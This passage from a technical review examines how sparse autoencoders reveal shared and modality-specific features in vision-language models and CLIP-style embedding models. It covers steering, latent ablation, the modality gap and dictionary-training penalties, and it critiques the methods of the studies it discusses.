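| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

For DINOv2, the extra loss made text directions work on image tokens. When Kravets and colleagues added the "dog" direction to the patches showing a cat on a couch, the model described a white and tan dog. When they subtracted "cat", it described a person in a white shirt sitting there. For CLIP, the extra loss made steering slightly worse, although image tokens fitted the text SAEs better. Steering may have worsened partly because CLIP spreads information about an object beyond the object's own patches, so editing only those patches misses much of it.

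With an ordinary projector, edits using text directions worked poorly for all three encoders. This fits the other measurements, since the edits were made in the first three layers, where image tokens don't yet resemble text. Forcing image tokens to resemble text did little harm to performance. On GQA, a test of questions about images, accuracy with DINOv2 fell from 43.5 to 42.1 percent for Gemma 2 2B and rose from 41.0 to 51.6 percent for Llama.

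### SAEs that learn from both kinds of token

An SAE trained only on text can't reveal a feature that only images activate. Rajaram and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of image and text tokens from LLaVA-NeXT 7B, whose developers had trained the language model along with the projector. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents each and covered layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of 32.

Human raters looked at the texts and images on which a latent fires, described the texts and the images separately, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. If they did, the latent counted as multimodal. The share of multimodal latents rose with depth, which agrees with the late alignment in Gemma. The sample seems to have been only about 25 latents per layer, though, so the estimate for any one layer is rough. Individual neurons showed the same increase, so it probably isn't a product of SAE training.

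Rajaram and colleagues also tested what controls the model's description of an image. They averaged the image-token activations for one kind of object, subtracted the average for another, and added the resulting vector to all the image tokens. This changed the descriptions predictably while preserving some of the scene. When they steered a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. A combination of just 20 latents reproduced most of the effect of such a vector.

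Rajaram and colleagues tried to steer LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens with the vectors the model uses to score output words, and with the activations it produces when it reads the objects' names. Neither worked better than random vectors. The model therefore seems to represent objects in images along different directions from the corresponding words, at least where steering has an effect.

By contrast, Murphy and Brostow found that word vectors from text-only language models did steer image tokens in Qwen3-VL 2B. Besides using a different model, they used vectors that take the later layers into account, which raw output vectors do not. Trying their vectors in LLaVA-NeXT would show whether the model or the method explains the difference.

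Steering with image vectors became less effective in later layers. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 had almost no effect. They conclude that the text tokens already contain the necessary image information by then.

That conclusion rests on a coherence score, which human raters checked by choosing the more grammatical of two answers. A model could lose information about the image and still write a fluent but wrong description. The drop in steering effects independently supports the conclusion, but a measure of factual accuracy would have been better than the coherence score. The conclusion also implies that good reconstructions of image tokens in late layers are weak evidence that an SAE works well, since the model may barely use those tokens.

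### Starting from the language model's dictionary

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, looked for features that change when a language model is trained on images. They used the stage-wise method from Bricken and colleagues, starting from text SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B. The multimodal models built on these were LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

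Batra and colleagues adapted the SAEs on 50,000 pairs of images and questions, using image tokens only, text tokens only, or both. In LLaVA-MORE, the text-token SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error and stayed closest to the original dictionary. The SAEs trained on image tokens, with or without text, diverged from it in early layers but were closer to it in deeper ones. Some of this difference comes from the setup, because the dictionary already fitted text and text-only training used fewer tokens. But the other studies also found that features were closer to the original directions in deep layers.

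For the rest of the study, they used the text-token SAEs, reasoning that the model does its multimodal work when text tokens read the image. They matched every latent in PaliGemma 2's adapted dictionary to the original one:

| Result | Share of latents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% | 410,709 |
| Rotated in place | 3.36% | 14,295 |
| No counterpart in the original dictionary | 0.23% | 971 |

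The 971 latents without a counterpart are the best candidates for new features, but the main experiments concern a different and much larger group of "adapted" latents. These are latents that are active on questions about images and whose directions are among the quarter that turned most. About 85,000 of PaliGemma 2's latents qualified. The table classifies at most 15,266 of these as rotated or new, so more than 80 percent of the adapted latents also count as preserved.

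The reason is the cut-off, which let a latent qualify with a cosine of up to 0.88 to its original direction. When Batra and colleagues repeated the adaptation with another seed in eight layers, the average cosine between the two runs was 0.93, and 16 percent of latents fell below 0.9. Differences between training runs alone can therefore turn a latent by this much. Batra and colleagues also changed the data and the model at once, unlike Bricken and colleagues, so they can't separate the two effects. The switch from web text to short questions about photographs might have turned some latents even if image training had left the language model unchanged.

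### Latents for spatial relations, unsafe requests and text in images

Within the adapted group, Batra and colleagues looked for latents that fire more often on questions about spatial relations than on ordinary questions about images. To exclude latents that detect words such as "left", they replaced the questions with neutral prompts and kept only latents that still fired. This left 711 in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 in PaliGemma 2, including some for "right side of", "touching" and "facing". Using similar searches in PaliGemma 2, they found 1,061 latents for unsafe requests and 1,070 for reading text in images.

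They then kept the text fixed and changed the image, which altered the average activation of the selected latents as follows.

| Latents | Another image | Plain grey image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe requests | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Text in images | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

The latents depend on the image, as Batra and colleagues conclude from the drops, but those for spatial relations depend on it only a little. They keep more than 90 percent of their activation without any visual information, so they seem to respond mostly to the text. They may well be language features that image training modified, rather than visual features.

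Batra and colleagues tested the latents' effects by removing one latent's direction at a time from the text tokens at every layer. For the latents they list, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations fell by an average of 10 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12 in PaliGemma 2 and 15 in InternVL3.5. Accuracy on general questions fell by at most 1.5 points. Removing random latents in PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by only half a point. This comparison may overstate how much the selected latents differ from random ones, because the lists are ordered by the size of the drop. If Batra and colleagues also chose the latents that way, the fair control would be the ten random latents with the largest drops, taken from a random set as large as the one they chose from.

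Removing the same ten PaliGemma 2 latents from an earlier checkpoint, which already had an image encoder and projector and lacked only the final instruction tuning, lowered accuracy by only 3 points on average. Batra and colleagues conclude that the model mostly acquired these features during multimodal finetuning and didn't inherit them from the language model. The result shows that instruction tuning made these directions more important, but it doesn't show that they were absent from Gemma 2.

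Steering had smaller effects, and although the latents helped, most of the improvement didn't depend on them. In the earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2, adding one spatial latent's direction raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points, and adding all ten raised it by 3.7. An ordinary steering vector, the difference between average activations for true and false captions, raised accuracy by 9.0 points when applied at one layer and 10.8 at several. Adding a latent's direction to the multi-layer version increased the gain to 12.6. On questions about text in images, the combined method raised accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary vector at one layer.

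Removing latents also reduced unsafe replies. The share of harmful requests that the model engaged with fell by an average of 9.7 percentage points across all 1,061 candidates, and by 18 to 28 points for the strongest latent in each of six categories. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that removing some candidates made the model's text incoherent instead of making it refuse, so they had to filter these out.

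### Broad and narrow visual concepts

Features can also differ between images and text in how specific they are. For instance, a model might have a shared feature for vehicles but separate visual and verbal features for jeeps. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises a dictionary into levels of specificity by training one SAE on activations from a vision-language model and a second on the first SAE's directions. The second SAE might reconstruct the first's direction for "jeep" from a few broader directions, including one for "vehicle" that also helps to reconstruct "truck".

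Zhao and colleagues argue that this works better than compressing the first SAE's activations. Suppose the first SAE has 1,000 latents with six active at a time, and a second SAE has 500 latents with two active. The first can produce about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sets of active latents, but the second only 124,750. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a second SAE with this kind of bottleneck can't reconstruct every combination accurately. Their method avoids the problem because it compresses the list of concepts instead of the combinations in which they occur.

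A method that trains two SAEs together reportedly finds more coherent groups of concepts in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA than earlier designs do, and it can steer a whole group at once. Because the SAEs train together, the second may push the first towards directions that are easy to group, so some of the hierarchy could come from the method. The method organises visual concepts but doesn't compare them with text features. Applying it to both image and text tokens could show whether broad concepts become shared at earlier layers than narrow ones. Such a result would fit what Koepke and colleagues found for separate image and text models, which agreed on coarse categories but not on details.

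### Why image tokens might resemble text in late layers

Late alignment may occur because the late layers of a language model turn the activation at every position into a prediction of the next word. Frozen Gemma would presumably do this at image tokens too, so a patch showing a dog might activate text latents for "dog" because those layers produce words from whatever they receive. The model can't be preparing its answer to the question at these positions, because in the model that Venhoff and colleagues built, image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it.

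If Gemma resembles LLaVA-NeXT, these text latents would appear after information from the image has moved to the question's tokens. They would then have correct labels but little influence on the answer. One could test this by setting Gemma's image tokens to zero from layer 18 onwards and measuring how many answers about the image change. If few do, the late match between image and text would be mostly a by-product.

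Freezing a language model is neither enough to produce alignment nor required for it, although a frozen model might be expected to reuse its text features because it can't learn new ones. Llama was frozen, but its image tokens never came to resemble text. With an ordinary projector and DINOv2, it still tied with Gemma 2 2B at 76.6 percent on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in an image. A language model can evidently use image tokens that its text SAEs describe badly. LLaVA-NeXT also had more shared latents in later layers, even though its language model had trained on images.

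Published layer-by-layer comparisons of text and image features seem to cover only language models that had already learned from text when developers added images. A model that learns from both throughout pretraining has more opportunity to develop shared features in early layers, but it could also develop separate features for each kind of input.

Gemma 3 would be a good place to start, because its pretraining data included images and *Gemma Scope 2* provides SAEs for every layer. A researcher could apply these text-trained SAEs to image tokens in Gemma 3 4B, measure the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations, then replace the image tokens with random vectors of the same length and repeat the test. If the SAEs reconstructed real image tokens well in early layers but not random vectors, the delay in Gemma 2 would probably come from attaching the image encoder after pretraining.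 If they reconstructed both well only in late layers, the convergence in reconstruction error would reflect how those layers process any input more than anything specific to images.

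## Image and text features in joint embedding models

CLIP, which supplies the image encoder in many vision-language models, maps a whole image or a whole caption to a single vector. Image and caption vectors have the same axes, so researchers can compare an image direction with a text direction without first fitting a map between them.

### Why images and captions stay apart

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on captioned images. Each training step takes a batch of matched pairs and computes a similarity s between every image and every caption. For image i, the loss is

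−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

where sᵢᵢ is the similarity to the image's own caption and the sum covers all the captions in the batch. A matching loss for each caption compares it with all the images. Training thus pulls matched pairs together and pushes the others apart.

The loss depends only on differences between similarities. If an image has a similarity of 2 with its own caption and 0 with the only other one, the loss is 0.13, and it stays 0.13 if both similarities fall by 1, to 1 and −1. A component that all images share and captions lack therefore doesn't change the loss if it lowers every image-caption similarity equally.

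*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that in trained models, images lie closer to other images, and captions to other captions, than images do to captions. This separation is called the modality gap. The form of the loss explains why training can leave a gap, but not what causes it. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) lists several suggested causes, including the tendency of encoders to put all their outputs in a narrow cone and mismatched pairs in the training data.

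### Latents that fire for one kind of input

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on 600,000 vectors each from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each latent, they computed a modality score:

average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on captions)

A latent that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, most scores were near 0 or 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When the researchers weighted latents by average strength, almost all the weight was near 0 or 1. They conclude that almost all latents respond mainly to one kind of input, but they show this in histograms and don't give a percentage.

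Random variation between SAEs doesn't explain the result. Across SAEs trained on SigLIP2 with five different seeds, the cosine similarity between matched latents averaged 0.16 overall, but 0.92 for the 512 strongest latents, which account for about 99 percent of total activation.

Latents that serve one kind of input can still link images with text, because CLIP compares whole vectors, not latents. If all directions have length 1 and we ignore the SAE's offset, the similarity between an image and a caption is a sum over pairs of latents:

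similarity = Σ zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(caption) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate a "bridge score" for an image latent and a caption latent by multiplying their activations by the cosine between their directions, then averaging this product over matched image-caption pairs. The product is the amount the two latents add to the similarity between an image and a caption. If both fire at 2 and the cosine is 0.6, they add 2.4. The score links a caption latent for "banana" to image latents for bananas on a table or in someone's hand. But it doesn't correct for how often latents fire, so two very common latents can score highly without helping CLIP tell the right caption from a wrong one.

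The SAE itself also causes some of the separation. Many latents fire only for images or only for captions, even though their directions barely distinguish the two. Suppose captions score up to 0.6 along some direction and images up to 0.5, with most of the scores overlapping. If a latent needs a score of 0.55 to be among the k that the SAE keeps, only captions will activate it. This can't explain all of the separation, because the directions of the strongest latents often separate images from captions well.

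### One concept with two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, propose that a joint embedding model can represent the same concept along different directions in images and text. In their model, an image and its caption have the same concept strengths z, but each concept has an image direction a and a text direction b:

image = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

caption = z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + …

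For example, suppose "dog" has the image direction (1, 0) and the text direction (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. If a photograph and its caption both contain "dog" at strength 2, their vectors are (2, 0) and (1.2, 1.6). An SAE with k = 1 can reconstruct both vectors perfectly by learning the two directions. On the photograph, its two latents score 2 and 1.2, so only the first fires. On the caption, they score 1.2 and 2, so only the second fires. The latents' modality scores are 1 and 0, so a researcher would count two single-modality latents for one concept.

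One shared latent could reconstruct both inputs, but less accurately. Its best direction is halfway between them, at about (0.89, 0.45), and it would fire at 1.79 on each. It would reconstruct both as (1.6, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.8, or 20 percent of each vector's squared length. Lee and colleagues prove that when concepts are very sparse and the dictionary is large enough, reconstruction alone favours separate latents.

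To test whether real directions differ, they trained separate SAEs on the image vectors and caption vectors of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They then measured how strongly the firing of each image latent correlated with that of each text latent over matched image-caption pairs. Latents that fired together more reliably had more similar directions, but even at correlations of 0.8 or more, the directions usually didn't coincide. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a firing correlation of 0.67, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

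This is good evidence that matched latents point in different directions, but less clear evidence that the model's concepts do. The natural baseline is the mismatch between two SAEs trained on the same image vectors with different seeds. The modality gap could also affect the learned directions. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) in both images and text, but every image vector also includes a constant (0, 0.5) and every caption vector a constant (0, −0.5). If the SAEs' offsets don't absorb these constants, the learned directions could be (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which have a cosine of 0.6. Subtracting the average image vector and the average caption vector before training would help rule this out.

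Lee and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a modality gap implies that at least one concept has two directions. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, so a gap could also come from features that only images have.

They suggest that training aligns common concepts better than rare ones, because common concepts contribute more to the similarity of matched pairs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that even among images, the same concept can have different directions in visually unrelated kinds of image, although newer encoders are more consistent.

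Lee and colleagues preserve both directions by keeping the two SAEs separate and only renumbering the text latents. They choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total firing correlation, so that image latent 500 and text latent 500, for example, should stand for the same concept. This pairing is a simplification, since the bridge scores link one latent to several others. It could also match a "dog" latent with one for leashes because the two often occur together.

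### Scoring whether a latent stands for one concept

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score latents in image encoders by how similar the images that activate them are. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, supplies the similarities:

score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

In this formula, aₙ is the latent's strength on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, and the sums cover all pairs of different images. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but then a latent that fires on few images could not score near 1, and many do. Suppose a latent fires at 1 on two parrots and at 0.5 on a ruler. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

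When people compared the top images for two latents, they judged the higher-scoring latent more focused 79 percent of the time. Agreement rose from 56 percent for nearly equal scores to 94 percent for very different ones. In each CLIP layer tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent scored at least 0.57 in an SAE of the same width and 1.00 in one 64 times as wide. These top scores are weak evidence about typical latents, since a latent that fires on just two near-identical photographs would score almost 1.

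The score also ignores text, so a latent that fires on photographs of dogs and captions about tax law could score highly. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compare the images that activate a latent with the captions that activate it, and give a score of zero to any latent that fires only on images or only on captions.

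### Training latents to serve both

Kaushik and colleagues want a single dictionary whose latents fire for both images and text. For the latent strengths z of an image and w of its caption, they add a penalty:

λ Σ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

If an image and its caption activate different latents at strength 1, the penalty is √1 + √1 = 2. If they activate the same latent, it is √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty therefore favors shared latents, unlike the crosscoder penalty that produced false chat-only latents. Each training step also masks the same random set of latents for the image and the caption, so both must be encoded with the remaining ones.

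They tested the dictionaries by classifying images with latents alone, picking the category whose text activates the most similar latents. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, accuracy was 65.7 percent with an ordinary SAE, 80.8 percent with the penalty, and 84.2 percent with both the penalty and masking. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 30.3, 35.4 and 37.3 percent. Classification with CLIP's original vectors reaches 91.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 68.6 percent on ImageNet. In a joint model of audio and text, the penalty raised accuracy at naming music genres from 37.6 to 70.5 percent.

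Dhimoïla and colleagues use a different criterion, Iso-Energy, under which a shared latent should have the same average squared strength on images and captions. In practice, they reward the SAE when a matched image and caption activate the same latents. Lee and colleagues compared both rewards with their own method on CLIP, using dictionaries with the same total number of parameters. The table's retrieval columns show how often the correct match ranked first.

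| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

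Matching afterwards gave the best retrieval results and did not increase the reconstruction error. The group-sparse penalty did slightly better on ImageNet, and the random masking that Kaushik and colleagues recommend might have improved it further. The poor result for Iso-Energy may depend on the SAE design, since Dhimoïla and colleagues used an SAE that selects its latents one at a time, while Lee and colleagues used TopK.

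*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) addresses a related problem with image tokens in the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where an ordinary latent for a park bench may also fire on the grass. Liao, Yang and Wei group neighbouring patches that attend to each other into regions, then add a training penalty that encourages each latent to cover a whole region and different regions to use different latents. At layer 15, the overlap between latents and regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is perfect. The descriptions of what activates a latent in images and in text also became about 3 percent more consistent on average, as judged by language models. That gain is small, but the penalty applies only to image tokens and so doesn't directly reward agreement with text.

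### Whether rewarded sharing was already there

In the dog example, merging the two latents adds 1.6 to the total reconstruction error. A reward of λ times the product of the two strengths, as in the analysis of Iso-Energy by Lee and colleagues, lowers the training loss by 1.79 × 1.79 × λ ≈ 3.2λ. Training therefore keeps the latents separate at λ = 0.4 and merges them at λ = 0.6, although the embeddings are the same. The number of shared latents thus depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

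A weak reward is more informative. In this one-concept case, Lee and colleagues prove that the latents merge only if

λ > 2(1 − c)/(1 + c)

where c is the cosine between the two directions. At λ = 0.1, c must be above about 0.905. If a weak reward produces many shared latents with almost no loss in reconstruction, the directions were probably close already. In the six models that Dhimoïla and colleagues tested, explained variance fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The group-sparse penalty raised the reconstruction error in the table by 17 percent, which suggests that it forced some different directions together.

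Dhimoïla and colleagues also tested their reward on artificial data with known features. When the image and text directions differed, SAEs with and without the reward recovered the features equally well, so the reward didn't create false shared latents. When the directions were identical, the ordinary SAE matched the true pattern of use for only 29 percent of features, compared with 52 percent with the reward. An ordinary SAE can therefore miss real sharing, which weakens single-modality latents as evidence of single-modality features. The simulation by Lee and colleagues was more favourable to ordinary SAEs, which did better than separate ones when the directions were identical.

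Kaushik and colleagues offer a proof that a dictionary with no shared latents can always be replaced by one in which every matched image and text activate at least one latent in common. But the new dictionary may need an extra latent for every pair in the data. For a million captioned photographs, that could mean a million extra latents, each of which could represent one photograph and its caption instead of a general concept.

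Dhimoïla and colleagues found more direct evidence by removing the single-modality latents from their dictionaries, which nearly closed the modality gap. Their measure of lost retrieval performance was at most 0.021 in five models, but 0.125 in the smallest CLIP model. They conclude that shared latents account for the whole link between images and text, while a few strong single-modality latents act as constant offsets. The result is partly built in, because the training reward encourages the dictionaries to use the same latents for matched images and captions. Repeating the training with shuffled captions would show how many shared latents the reward can produce when the pairs have nothing in common.

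Some sharing between images and text is visible without a dictionary. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog". Its accuracy of 68.6 percent on ImageNet's 1,000 categories means text directions pick out the right images fairly well. They can do this without coinciding with the image directions. In the two-dimensional example, the text direction for "dog" gives the dog photograph a score of 1.2 and an image with no dog, at (0, 0), a score of zero.
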